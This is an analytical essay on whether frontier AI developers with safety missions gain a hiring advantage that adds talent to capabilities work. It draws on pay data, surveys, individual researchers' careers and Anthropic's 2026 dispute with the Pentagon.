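# Safety missions as a recruiting advantage for frontier AI capabilities work

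## The argument and its premises

Frontier developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI are among the best known, and they compete for many of the same researchers. Some also have a safety mission, meaning that they publicly claim to exist to make advanced AI go well and make commitments to support that claim. According to one argument, this mission gives them a recruiting advantage. It attracts able researchers who would refuse to work for any other developer, and they accept less than market pay, so frontier development gains talent it would otherwise lack.

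Lazzaro (2024) presented an early version of the first half of the argument in a press article, *AI companies are competing for talent with more than pay packages*, suggesting that a developer's demonstrated commitment to safety might come to matter in hiring alongside money and access to chips. The full argument goes further, combining claims about what researchers want, what they earn and what they work on. Any of these claims could be false even if the others are true.

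### What the researchers do

A frontier developer's main product is a large general-purpose model. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) lists three ingredients that make such models predictably better: training data, computation and improved algorithms. All three depend on staff, who collect and clean the data, keep huge numbers of specialised chips working together through a training run, or design new algorithms and test them in small experiments before the company risks an expensive run on them. The first long phase of training, pretraining, gives a model its general knowledge. Later phases, many of which use reinforcement learning (training by reward for good results), enable it to answer questions or write software. Fortune (2025) places the scientists who oversee this training at the top of the industry's status hierarchy.

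Capabilities work is research and engineering that makes models more capable, including pretraining, reinforcement learning and the infrastructure for both. Safety work is research that aims to make models behave as intended, or to detect when they do not.

Safety and capabilities research overlap in practice. Anthropic sorts its research into three types. Capabilities research makes models more efficient or better at tasks in general. "Alignment capabilities" research develops training methods that make models more helpful, honest and harmless. "Alignment science" tests how well those methods work and whether a model is aligned, for instance through mechanistic interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network.

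Alignment capabilities research is hard to separate from product development because it includes reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare a model's answers, and training pushes the model towards the kind they prefer, which makes it both better behaved and a better product. Anthropic acknowledged in 2023 that people in AI safety often debate whether RLHF was "really" safety research, and answered that it was. Even if RLHF is safety research, a researcher who joins to do this sort of work also improves what the company sells.

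### Why a few hundred people matter so much

Frontier developers employ thousands of people but compete hardest for a small fraction of them. Mealha (2026), in *Million-dollar salaries, billion-dollar stakes*, estimates that perhaps a few hundred people can currently build frontier systems at scale. Chief executives, including Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Sam Altman of OpenAI, have personally led recruiting campaigns. Altman claimed in 2025 that Meta had offered some OpenAI employees packages of $100 million.

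*The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, gives ballpark figures for annual pay: about $50,000 for a postdoctoral researcher, roughly a million dollars for an ordinary researcher at a frontier developer, and more than $30 million for a star. To explain the gap, Epoch AI turns to what the economist Sherwin Rosen called the superstar effect, in which small differences in ability produce large differences in pay. It finds the explanation that stars are vastly better at the job very incomplete.

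The effect requires that one person's work reach a very large market and that several lesser workers be a poor substitute for one better worker. AI research meets both conditions. A handful of models serves close to a billion ChatGPT users, so a slight improvement to a model benefits all of them. And computing power limits how many large experiments a developer can run, however many researchers it employs. In Epoch AI's illustration, a company has room for ten large experiments, from which a star would extract three insights and a "merely very good" researcher two. Hiring a second very good researcher does little, because the company still ends up with roughly the same two insights. Race dynamics raise researchers' pay further, since a company that believes the winner takes an enormous prize will pay a lot for a slightly better chance of winning. Trade secrets also raise pay, because a senior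 researcher remembers the results of experiments that a rival would have to spend a fortune to repeat.

These salaries may be a poor measure of what a recruit adds. If the superstar effect accounts for most of the pay gap, a researcher who earns thirty times as much as a colleague may be only somewhat better, and the salary will greatly overstate how much a developer's research would suffer without that person.

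Much of the pay at this level is equity, meaning shares or rights to shares, which employees usually receive in stages over several years. Mealha cites alleged leaks that the package of Alexandr Wang, who has a leading role in Meta's superintelligence division, includes $1 million in base salary, several million in bonuses, and between $100 million and $150 million in equity over five years. Equity makes job offers hard to compare because its value depends on how the company fares after the employee has signed.

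### Two companies that recruited on a mission

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit, with Altman and Elon Musk as co-chairs and the machine-learning researcher Ilya Sutskever as research director. In its founding announcement, OpenAI (2015) said its goal was to advance digital intelligence in the way most likely to benefit humanity, without needing to earn a financial return. Funders committed $1 billion, though the founders expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it in the next few years. The announcement was also a pitch to researchers. The founders said they believed the goal and the structure were right, and added, "We hope this is what matters most to the best in the field." The text mentioned safety only briefly. *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015), which reproduced the text the day it was released, includes the wish that AI be as broadly and evenly distributed "as is possible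 safely", but the version now on OpenAI's site lacks "safely".

Anthropic followed in 2021. Lazzaro traces it to executives who left OpenAI in 2020 because they thought OpenAI was putting commercial products ahead of safety. When it announced $124 million in funding, Anthropic (2021) called itself "an AI safety and research company", led by the siblings Dario Amodei as chief executive and Daniela Amodei as president. The announcement lists the team's earlier research, which includes both safety work, such as a paper on concrete problems in AI safety, and capabilities work, such as the language model GPT-3. Anthropic says it builds frontier models because the most serious safety problems might arise only in systems near human level, so safety researchers need such systems to study. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its prospectus for investors, sets out its legal commitments.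 The company must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and a public purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. A trust whose members have no financial stake generally has the power to elect a majority of the board. Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq exchange in November 2026 and raised $81.3 billion, the largest initial public offering in history according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

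### The argument in five steps

Written out, the argument has four premises and a conclusion.

1. Some able researchers are refusers: they would join a developer with a safety mission but would turn down every other frontier developer at any realistic pay.
2. A safety mission attracts refusers, and the developer can tell them apart from applicants who merely say the right things.
3. These recruits accept less pay than rivals would give them for similar work.
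4. Once inside, they do capabilities work, or they take on other tasks and so free colleagues to do it.
5. Therefore the frontier gains talent that it would otherwise lack.

Some people use the conclusion to argue that a careful company can keep up with less careful ones, while others use it to argue that conscientious people are speeding up the development of a dangerous technology.

The premises are independent of each other, as the difference between refusal and low pay shows. Suppose a researcher has an offer of $2 million a year from Google DeepMind but joins Anthropic for $1.5 million because she prefers its purpose. She has given up $500,000 a year for the mission (a mission discount), but she is not a refuser, because if Anthropic had not existed, she would have joined Google DeepMind and still worked at the frontier.

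Now suppose another researcher, a refuser, would rather teach at a university than work for any developer except Anthropic. He may still earn the full $2 million if Anthropic pays everyone at his level the same and doesn't know the lowest pay he would accept (his reservation wage). He would then take no pay cut, even though he is the one whose hiring adds to frontier work.

The conclusion can therefore hold without the premise about lower pay. If refusers exist, join and contribute to capabilities work, the frontier has gained people, whatever they earn. Lower pay also supports the conclusion, but more weakly. A developer that saves on salaries can spend the savings on more researchers or chips, but these might otherwise have gone to a rival. So a proven mission discount would show that a safety-focused developer pays less for its staff, but not whether the frontier as a whole gains anything.

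The argument can also fail at other steps. Refusers might exist but never apply, because no developer's mission convinces them. They might join but work only on interpretability, without freeing anyone else for capabilities work, in which case the developer gains a lot of safety research but the frontier moves no faster. The number of refusers also depends on what counts as realistic pay. A researcher who would have turned down $2 million from Meta might accept $100 million, so the group could shrink as offers grow even if nobody's convictions change.

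Even if refusers do join and do the work, frontier development may gain less than their full contribution. A developer with one open post that hires a refuser turns somebody else away. If the runner-up was nearly as good and ends up outside the frontier, the gain is only the small difference between the two. If the runner-up adds to another frontier developer's staff, the gain is larger. Whatever the refuser would have contributed in another career must also be subtracted, since a university researcher may publish methods that every developer then uses. Epoch AI's account of scarcity suggests that the additional talent left after these deductions could be substantial for a recruit at the very top, where a runner-up is a poor replacement, and slight for a competent engineer whom dozens of applicants could replace.

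### What would count as evidence

Statements of principle are weak evidence that refusers exist, since people give up nothing by turning down a hypothetical offer. A researcher's refusal of a large, concrete offer from a rival is stronger evidence. The strongest evidence is what such researchers do when there is no developer they trust to go to. Those who stay in universities or nonprofits are refusers, while those who join Google DeepMind after a year or two had only a preference that a good enough offer could overcome.

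Testimony is stronger evidence about attraction and selection, because recruits and recruiters can say why people applied and how the company chose among them. The details of the hiring process matter as much as the motives people report, because an interview question about AI risk filters out very few people if applicants can learn the right answer beforehand. A source told Axios that Dario Amodei has expressed concern about new people coming to Anthropic for the money rather than the mission (*AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem*, 2026).

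The best evidence that researchers accept lower pay to work on a safety mission would be two offers made to the same person at the same time for the same kind of job, with the equity valued as of that day. Few such pairs become public. Comparisons of average salaries can mislead, because researchers also trade pay for other things. Axios lists access to computing power, influence over what gets built and the freedom to follow one's own technical approach, and any of these may be why a researcher takes a pay cut to join a safety-focused developer. Experiments can isolate the effect of purpose by randomly varying what job-seekers learn about an employer, but applying the results to people with million-dollar offers requires a further argument.

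Job assignments, paper authorship and team sizes are evidence of what recruits go on to do. It is much harder to observe whether a safety researcher contributes to capabilities work indirectly, by freeing a colleague to do it, because that requires knowing what the colleague would otherwise have been doing.

Jan Leike's move from OpenAI to Anthropic prompted Lazzaro's article. Leike co-led the OpenAI team responsible for keeping future, more powerful systems under control. In May 2024 Leike resigned, saying that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and within weeks joined Anthropic in what sounded like almost the same job. This is decent evidence that a safety mission can attract a senior researcher, but it includes no information about pay. Because the job was safety work, the move supports the claim about capabilities only if Leike's team improved Anthropic's products or freed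 other people to do so.

The conclusion is about what would have happened if the safety-focused developer did not exist, which nobody can observe. The closest evidence is data on where people move between jobs. A developer that hires mainly from universities and unrelated industries is more likely to be enlarging the frontier workforce than one that hires mainly from rivals, which is probably just redistributing it. But a university hire might have gone to a rival anyway, and a hire from a rival might otherwise have left the frontier. Leike, for example, had already resigned from OpenAI, and without Anthropic he might have left frontier developers altogether.

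## Researchers who would refuse other developers

Leike joined Anthropic so soon after leaving OpenAI in May 2024 that nobody learned whether he would have accepted a similar post at Google DeepMind. Most evidence about researchers who would refuse other developers has the same gap. As long as a developer with a safety mission is hiring, a researcher who would never work for its rivals makes the same choice as one who only slightly prefers it.

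### Preference, price and refusal

Researchers who favour a developer with a safety mission can take three attitudes towards its rivals. Some would choose Anthropic over Google DeepMind at equal pay, but a somewhat better offer would change their minds. Others would work for a rival only for substantial extra pay, perhaps $500,000 a year, to make up for a purpose they value less. Refusers would not work for a rival at any realistic salary, and the argument's first premise concerns only this group.

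A researcher who turns down another developer's offer may only want more money. Suppose she earns $1.5 million a year at Anthropic and would want $2.5 million to move to Google DeepMind, so she declines its offer of $2 million. If Anthropic then closed, her best option outside frontier development might be a university post at $200,000, and she might accept the same offer from Google DeepMind. She was sincere when she turned down an extra $500,000 a year, but she is not a refuser, because a refuser would still choose the university over Google DeepMind.

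Realistic pay also varies, since stars earn many times as much as ordinary researchers. Suppose a researcher would leave a university for Meta, but only for at least $5 million. She counts as a refuser if she is an ordinary researcher, because Meta will never offer her that much, but not if she is a star, because Meta may well offer it. Other things being equal, refusers should therefore be rarer among stars, whose recruitment would add the most. But wealth may make stars more likely to refuse, since a researcher who already has $50 million can afford to ignore the next offer.

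### Hard cases

Someone who rejects Meta but would join Google DeepMind is not a refuser. Her objection to Meta may be sincere and may cost her a lot of money, but Anthropic's existence affects only which frontier developer employs her. Such selective objections are probably common. In a survey of 524 researchers who had published at the top machine-learning conferences, respondents placed low trust in Facebook (now Meta) to shape AI in the public interest, but moderate trust in most other Western technology companies.

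A researcher might refuse other developers only until his savings run out. If he would have joined OpenAI after eighteen months, a job at Anthropic adds eighteen months of work to the frontier rather than a whole career. Those months could still matter a great deal. Nick Joseph, who leads pretraining at Anthropic, told the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours in 2024 that only tens of people had been working on large language models in 2021, compared with thousands by the time of the interview. He thought he had probably had far more potential for impact in 2021, although he had become better at the job since.

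Some researchers cannot hold out for nearly as long as eighteen months. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, a proposal for a coordinated walkout, notes that researchers in the United States on visas such as the H-1B have 60 days to find a new sponsor after losing a job. A researcher in that position who objects to every rival may have to choose between joining one and leaving the country.

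People who would otherwise be academics or work at a safety nonprofit are harder to classify, because they may be unwilling to work for the other developers, or those developers may have no job that suits them. If Anthropic hires a philosopher whose speciality no other developer wants, he had no rival offer to refuse. Staying at a university is evidence of refusal only when a rival would have hired the person. Counting all of Anthropic's recruits from universities as refusers would therefore overstate the number.

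The definition also leaves out people who object to all frontier development, including Anthropic's. They won't join a frontier developer because of its safety mission, though their convictions may be the strongest.

### What staff say about their own choices

Leike's statements suggest that he preferred to do his research at OpenAI, but that there was a limit to what he would put up with. He wrote that he had joined because he thought OpenAI would be "the best place in the world to do this research", according to Quartz. In his resignation statement, he said he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its core priorities "for quite some time" before they reached a breaking point (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*).

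Resources may have mattered to Leike as much as principle. Lazzaro recounts that OpenAI never gave his team the resources it had promised, and Leike described his move to Anthropic as a way to continue the same mission. His new team's topics were to include how to supervise AI systems and how to automate alignment research. Another developer that offered the computing power and took the work seriously might also have recruited him. He refused to stay at OpenAI as it stood in 2024, which is much narrower than refusing every developer except Anthropic.

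Joseph's career comes closer to what the argument describes. He told 80,000 Hours that he had planned to do a PhD in economics and work on global poverty. During an internship at GiveWell, which evaluates charities, colleagues urged him to worry about AI instead. He thought they were crazy but kept debating them and felt he kept losing. After a few years he was convinced enough to go into AI. The economics route had also turned out to be longer and less promising than he expected.

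He then worked on computer vision at Vicarious, a company that had set out to build general AI but had shifted towards robotics. He applied to OpenAI's safety team three times before it hired him. About eight months after he joined, all the team's leads left, most of them to start Anthropic. He followed because he shared their values and had been at OpenAI mainly to work on safety.

Concern about AI risk seems to have brought Joseph into the field, and he now runs the most central kind of capabilities work. But he was clearly willing to work for developers other than Anthropic, since he had worked at one company that aimed to build general AI and had applied repeatedly to another. If he joined frontier development because of a safety mission, it was OpenAI's. It is much less clear whether he would have stayed at OpenAI in 2021 without Anthropic to go to, because the people he had come to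 work with were leaving. He might have found another safety job there, gone to a different developer or left frontier development.

Joseph also said that a "shockingly large number" of his colleagues had spent a long time in theoretical physics before learning enough engineering to switch. Many of them could presumably have remained physicists. Their backgrounds show that Anthropic recruits from outside the industry, but not whether these recruits would have turned down OpenAI. Physicists with the right skills can find work at any frontier developer.

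Joe Carlsmith is the most explicit of these researchers about his reasons. He is a philosopher who spent nearly seven years at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, mostly studying risks from advanced AI. In late 2025 he left to help Anthropic design the character of its Claude models and the written principles that guide their behaviour. He said publicly that this might be his best way to help the transition to advanced AI go well, and that the work suited his background especially well. He was more comfortable joining Anthropic than he would have been joining some of its competitors, because he thought better of its attitude to safety.

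He put the probability that the technology would destroy humanity's future in double digits. He thought no developer had an adequate plan for building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and that a wiser and better coordinated world would not allow any company, including Anthropic, to try. He also took seriously the complaint that Anthropic already employed too much of the AI safety community's talent. He still judged that Anthropic did more good than harm, though he was less sure of this than he would have liked.

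Despite those beliefs, Carlsmith does not reason like someone who would refuse to work for other developers. He said that whether Anthropic was good for the world did not settle whether he should work there, provided that his own work did good. He knew people doing safety work at institutions he considered much more likely to be harmful than Anthropic, and he thought they were right to be there. By that reasoning he could take a job at OpenAI or Google DeepMind if the work were valuable enough. Money also mattered to him. He decided to accept Anthropic's equity for the time being, partly so that he could donate and partly for his own and his family's security.

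Without Anthropic, Carlsmith might well have stayed in the nonprofit world, since the job that attracted him was working on Claude. If so, he is one of the people Anthropic brings in from outside who are not refusers. His case also suggests that researchers' estimates of the danger are a poor guide to which employers they would reject. Someone who thinks the danger is very high may want to keep away from frontier developers or to be inside one when it makes the important decisions.

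Coxon's refusal had a more visible cost. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that he left Anthropic two months before his equity would have vested. PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) says he had spent three years doing research at OpenAI and Anthropic. But he was also rejecting Anthropic, the safety-branded developer.

None of these people has said publicly that he would have turned down every other developer whatever it paid, so their testimony offers no clear, named example of a refuser. That is not strong evidence against the premise, because employees have little reason to volunteer such a statement, and the people who explain their careers at length tend to be senior or unusually reflective. Joseph was also pitching Anthropic to potential applicants in the same interview, so he was unlikely to say that he would have been just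 as happy elsewhere.

### Worry without refusal

Researchers who worry about AI work at all of the large developers, which suggests that most of them would not refuse to work at a developer they distrust. In July 2026 more than a thousand employees signed Pacing the Frontier, a public statement that asked for Washington's help in building a plan to slow AI down (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). A copy of the list saved on 28 July by the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026, *Pacing the Frontier*) has 1,134 signatories, including 533 employees of Anthropic, 330 of OpenAI, 191 of Google and 62 of Meta.

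Anthropic's share is striking because Google and Meta are far larger companies. Worried researchers do seem to gather at Anthropic, as one would expect if many of them at least prefer it. But OpenAI, Google and Meta together employed 583 of the signatories, more than Anthropic did. These people were worried enough to ask for a slowdown, yet they worked for developers that a refuser would turn down. A count of concerned researchers would therefore greatly exaggerate the number of refusers. Some of the 583 may have joined before they became worried, and others may stay because they hope to influence their employer.

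Surveys of the wider field suggest that the concerns a safety mission appeals to are not widespread. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) analysed answers from 4,260 researchers who had published AI-related papers, 77 percent of whom worked in universities or research organisations. Of the 3,718 who answered the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?", only 3 percent (roughly 110 people) named existential risk, the risk that AI destroys humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. Another 4 percent named alignment and control. Malicious use was the most common answer, at about 11 percent. In the survey as a whole, 87 percent of respondents thought that AI's benefits outweighed its risks or balanced them.

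These figures do not rule out a meaningful number of refusers. O'Donovan and colleagues drew their sample from a pool of about 165,000 authors, and 3 percent of that pool would be nearly 5,000 people. Nobody knows what proportion of those have the skills to build frontier systems and would refuse every developer but one, but if it were one in fifty, an invented figure, there would be about a hundred refusers. Mealha estimates that a few hundred people can do the work. People can also refuse a developer for other reasons, such as its military contracts or its concentration of power, and about 4 percent chose concentration of power as their chief worry. The answers date from June and July 2024, so they may understate how worried researchers are now.

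Even safety specialists do not generally object to capabilities work on principle. In *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024) report that the roughly 125 alignment researchers who responded did not regard capabilities and alignment research as mutually exclusive. Someone with that view may dislike a particular developer but has no general reason to avoid frontier work.

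Survey questions about military work come closer to measuring refusal, because respondents say how they would feel about doing a specific kind of job. In 2019 CSET, a policy research organisation at Georgetown University, surveyed 160 AI professionals at US companies about working on AI projects for the Department of Defense. Only 7 percent felt extremely negative about it, and CSET found little outright rejection, although protests at Google in 2018 over Project Maven, a military AI contract, had given the impression that such people were unwilling to work with the Pentagon.

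Most respondents' willingness depended on the conditions. They were more willing to work on humanitarian projects than on battlefield ones, and more willing if the funding was only for basic research. According to CSET, stronger commitments to safety and privacy would have made around 40 percent more willing. This suggests that a developer with a safety mission can sway a large minority of technical staff if its commitments are credible. It is weaker evidence that many researchers would refuse other developers, because people whose answer changes with the terms might also accept a rival that improved its own. The survey is also old, and its questions were about projects for one customer, not about employers.

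### Why stated refusals overstate real ones

*Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (Abdalla, Abdalla and colleagues, 2026) provides the best recent evidence on how far people's stated objections affect where they apply for jobs. The researchers surveyed 129 computer science students and recent graduates in Canada and the United States. They first asked which companies respondents had applied to and how they ranked various features of a job, and only afterwards how they felt about their labour serving five troubling purposes or practices, including military use, invasion of privacy and environmental damage. When respondents' concerns clashed with their applications, the researchers showed them examples of the company's conduct and asked for an explanation.

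Pay ranked highest among the listed considerations, with an average position of 2.31 out of 7, and ethical concerns ranked lowest, at 5.01. About 65 percent of respondents had applied to at least one of five large technology companies (Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft). Among those who had expressed concern about a practice and had applied to a company involved in it, only 55 percent said they were now less likely to apply for jobs there. That figure reflects what they said they would do after reading about the company's conduct, so the share who actually stopped applying may well be lower.

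The explanations closely match the distinction between wanting more money to take a job and refusing it at any salary. One respondent wrote that an application was "contingent on how much they are willing to buy my morals from me". Around a fifth of those who would not change their minds said that prestige and salary outweighed their concerns. Others said they needed any job they could get. Some said that the company would hire somebody else anyway, or that their own role would be too far from the objectionable project to matter. A frontier researcher who disapproves of a developer's race to build superintelligence could say the same about working on its coding tools.

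People may also describe themselves as more principled than they are. In the survey, 30 percent said military use of their labour concerned them, but they estimated that only 17 percent of their field felt the same. Abdalla and colleagues take this to mean that students underestimate how much their colleagues care. It could equally mean that some respondents overstated their own concern and judged others' more accurately.

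A student who fears homelessness in a poor job market can hardly refuse any employer, whereas an experienced frontier researcher can live on savings and find a comfortable job outside frontier development. A person who believes that an employer may help to cause human extinction also has a stronger reason to stay away than a person who dislikes its privacy record. Both differences suggest that senior AI researchers are more likely than these students to actually refuse. But frontier researchers would have to turn down far larger offers, which may reach $10 million.

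No published survey appears to directly count researchers who would refuse to work for other developers. Such a survey would have to name the developers, state pay that respondents could realistically command, and ask what they would do if the developer they trust were not an option. The surveys described here ask about worries, trust, or military and other objectionable work. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* similarly criticizes previous surveys for recording researchers' beliefs without establishing when they would act on them. It proposes asking staff at frontier developers whether they would sign a pledge to stop capabilities work for a fixed number of months if enough colleagues at every developer did the same.

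That would be more informative than another opinion survey, though stopping work temporarily alongside one's peers is a much smaller sacrifice than refusing permanently and alone. It would also be hard to carry out. Somebody would have to confirm that respondents worked at frontier developers without alerting their employers or linking names to answers, and the proposal doesn't fully solve this problem. A survey limited to frontier staff would also miss researchers who work at universities and nonprofits because no developer has persuaded them to join.

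## How a safety mission attracts and selects recruits

A researcher who stays at a university because she distrusts frontier developers will not join one merely because it calls itself safe, since any company that wants to hire her has a reason to say that whether or not it is true. A developer that hopes to recruit such researchers therefore has to convince them that it is sincere. It also has to distinguish them from applicants who have learned to talk like them. Economists call the first task signalling and the second screening.

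### Making a mission believable

In 2025, Anthropic told applicants on its careers page, *Join the team making AI safe*, that "the mission is what we're all here for". This may be true, but an insincere company could easily publish the same sentence. A costly signal is more convincing because it requires a sacrifice that an insincere employer would refuse to make.

Suppose two companies claim to put safety first and only one means it. Each would gain $1 billion, through easier hiring and a better reputation, if researchers believed the claim. Turning down a dangerous contract would cost either company $3 billion. The insincere company keeps the contract, because it would lose more than it gained by turning it down. The sincere company also wants to avoid the harm, and it turns the contract down if avoiding the harm is worth more than $2 billion to it. Researchers can then tell the companies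 apart. But if turning down the contract also brought in $2.5 billion from admiring customers, both companies would profit from doing so, and researchers couldn't use the decision to tell which one was sincere.

The earliest such sacrifice that Anthropic claims to have made dates from 2022. Dario Amodei told an audience at the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic had delayed the first version of Claude by roughly six months, shortly before ChatGPT came out, because it was unsure of the model's safety and did not want to set off a race. According to TIME's *Inside Anthropic*, the decision probably cost the company billions of dollars. Amodei said the delay "set the culture of the company", according to a transcript by The Singju Post. The delay was a weaker signal to outsiders, who could not easily tell a principled delay from a product that wasn't ready.

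Amodei believes that such acts bring in recruits. In late 2026 he wrote that Anthropic had recruited thousands of candidates and that many had joined because it was known for "some responsible or positive practice". According to *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies why* (Fore, 2026), he asks each of them to tell the companies they turned down about that practice. A chief executive has an interest in giving this account, but it does at least address why people accepted real offers. It is poor evidence about people who would never work for a rival, because candidates with a rival's offer to turn down have usually interviewed there, and someone determined never to work there would have little reason to interview.

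The habit also undermines Anthropic's advantage. Amodei said in 2024 that after about five such messages, a rival gets sick of them and sets up a team doing the same thing. If so, the practice no longer gives a recruit a reason to prefer Anthropic.

### The dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic's most public test came in February 2026, in a dispute with the Pentagon over the use of Claude. The previous July, the Pentagon had awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, and Anthropic's covered classified work. The Pentagon then tried to renegotiate Anthropic's contract so that the military could put Claude to "all lawful use". According to TIME (2026), Anthropic accepted most of the changes but insisted that the Pentagon not use Claude for mass surveillance of American citizens or in fully autonomous weapons, which choose their final targets without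 a human.

Anthropic's refusal was narrow. The company supported military use of its models in general, and the armed forces reportedly used Claude in the January operation that captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. It objected to autonomous weapons because Claude was not yet reliable enough to control them, not because it considered such weapons wrong. It did not object to lawful mass surveillance of foreigners. The refusal would therefore have had little appeal to a researcher who opposes all military work.

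Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Amodei until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the Pentagon's terms or have the government label Anthropic a "supply-chain risk". Amodei refused. President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Claude, and Hegseth announced the label, which the government had previously applied only to foreign companies. Hegseth also said that companies doing business with the government could not do business with Anthropic. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, defended the decision, saying Anthropic's stance put troops at risk.

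OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon that evening. Altman said the agreement respected similar principles, including a ban on domestic mass surveillance and human responsibility for the use of force, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* (2026). He later conceded that the timing had looked "opportunistic", and OpenAI said it had amended the deal to adopt Anthropic's limits more clearly. Legal experts told TIME that nobody could verify that claim without seeing the full contract. A researcher comparing the two companies could therefore see clearly that they had taken different risks, but not whether their principles differed.

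### How staff at rival developers responded

Many employees of rival developers took Anthropic's side. *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (Nolan, 2026) reports that nearly 900 people at the two companies signed an open letter urging their employers to refuse the same two uses. Nearly 100 of them worked at OpenAI, according to an Atlantic report that Hvylya relayed. The Decoder reported that more than 100 Google AI employees wrote separately to Jeff Dean, the company's chief scientist, to demand the same limits. When Anthropic sued the government in March, more than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Dean, filed a brief supporting it.

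The signatories wanted their own employers to behave more like Anthropic, which is different from wanting to work at Anthropic. They would have had less reason to leave if Google and OpenAI had agreed. But by May, Google had followed OpenAI and xAI in allowing military use of its models, and Fortune (2026) judged that staff protest had lost much of the power it had in 2018, when employees forced Google out of Project Maven.

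Only two senior departures from OpenAI featured prominently in the coverage. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led hardware and robotics, resigned over the Pentagon deal. She said surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorisation deserved more deliberation than they had received. Her resignation is good evidence that OpenAI lost a senior employee because of the deal, but it did not in itself give Anthropic a recruit.

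Max Schwarzer, OpenAI's vice president of research, moved to Anthropic to do research on reinforcement learning, which is capabilities work. His public explanation was mostly about the work and the people there, rather than the dispute. He wanted to return to technical research, and many of the people he most trusted had joined Anthropic over the previous couple of years, according to exchange4media's *OpenAI’s VP of Research Max Schwarzer joins Anthropic* (2026). He also looked forward to supporting his friends there "at this important time", and Inshorts' *OpenAI VP of Research quits amid mass exodus by ChatGPT users* quotes his praise for the company's "talent, research taste and values". The dispute may have hastened his decision or made it easier to announce. Either way, his move shifted research talent from one frontier developer to another.

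Meyer argues in *Mission as Management* that the dispute gave Anthropic a recruiting advantage that pay could not match, because people who care about such questions now know where to apply. That is plausible, and Anthropic did attract at least one unlikely recruit: James Baker, who had run the Pentagon's internal think tank, joined as a strategist while the government was still withdrawing Claude from federal use (*Former head of ‘Pentagon’s think tank’ joins Anthropic*, Washington Technology, 2026). But Meyer gives no figures for applications before and after the dispute. The press also focused on employees of rival developers, who were already working at the frontier. If the refusal persuaded university researchers who had previously turned down every developer, the press did not give them similar attention.

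### Whether the refusal was costly

After Anthropic refused, the government's response appeared to put the company on course to lose billions of dollars in potential revenue, the Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. According to Axios' *Anthropic vs. White House puts $60 billion at risk* (2026), the dispute also endangered more than $60 billion that over 200 investors had put into the company.

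The contract was a small part of this, since its full $200 million was only about 2 percent of the $9 billion in annual recurring revenue that Anthropic had in December 2025, according to the journalist Derek Thompson. The serious threat was Hegseth's boycott, which could have reached suppliers and investors such as Google. The formal designation was narrower, and Anthropic said it applied only to military contracts.

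The refusal also brought in customers. The day after the deadline, Claude displaced ChatGPT as the top iPhone app, and more than a million people a day were signing up. By March, annual recurring revenue had passed $20 billion. Much of that growth was unrelated to the dispute, because Anthropic's coding tools were already selling extremely fast before it began. Still, Axios concluded in August that it was unclear whether the refusal had reduced Anthropic's revenue.

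Caution had helped Anthropic commercially before. Fortune (2025) reported that the company's focus on safety reassured corporate customers, who saw its models as less risky than competitors'. Amodei has described "synergies" between safety and sales. A company that cared only about profit might therefore have cultivated the same reputation. Amodei maintains that the mission has been expensive overall, and wrote in November 2026 that Anthropic had given up revenue and substantial parts of its commercial lead.

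The refusal was probably still a costly signal, because Anthropic expected to lose by it when it made the decision. It knew about the threatened designation days beforehand and could not have counted on a million sign-ups a day. Fortune reported that the company's October prospectus still listed the feud among the risks to investors, so the danger has not entirely passed. But researchers who learned about the dispute months later, when the company was richer than ever, had less reason to be impressed than those who watched it happen.

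In the same week, in late February, Anthropic gave safety researchers a reason for doubt by dropping a binding commitment. Since 2023, it had promised to pause development of a model if it could not guarantee in advance that its safety measures were adequate. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Under the new policy, Anthropic promises to delay development if its leaders think both that it is leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. Recruits who fear losing control of AI probably care more about the promise to pause than about the terms of a military contract, and Anthropic had shown that it would withdraw that promise under competitive pressure.

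### The culture interview

Every candidate at Anthropic has a culture interview with an employee the company has nominated for the task, according to Axios. TIME reported that the interview is partly meant to screen out people who aren't motivated by the mission. One applicant told Axios that the interviewer asked how they would feel if Anthropic someday abandoned its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock went to zero as a result. Others remembered a milder question about safety trade-offs that might reduce revenue. A former employee said that the company suggests questions to interviewers but doesn't give them a full script, which could explain the difference.

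Accounts also conflict about when interviewers began asking about the stock. Two former employees told Axios that the question had not previously been part of the interview, but posts on Blind, an anonymous workplace forum, indicate that candidates faced it in 2025. TIME printed a version in its 6 April 2026 issue, months before Axios reported the question as a scoop in August. Daniela Amodei has said that Anthropic had a culture interview "since day one". Most likely, the interview is as old as the company and the question dates from about 2025, after the two former employees had been interviewed. By then the shares were valuable enough that losing them would be a serious matter.

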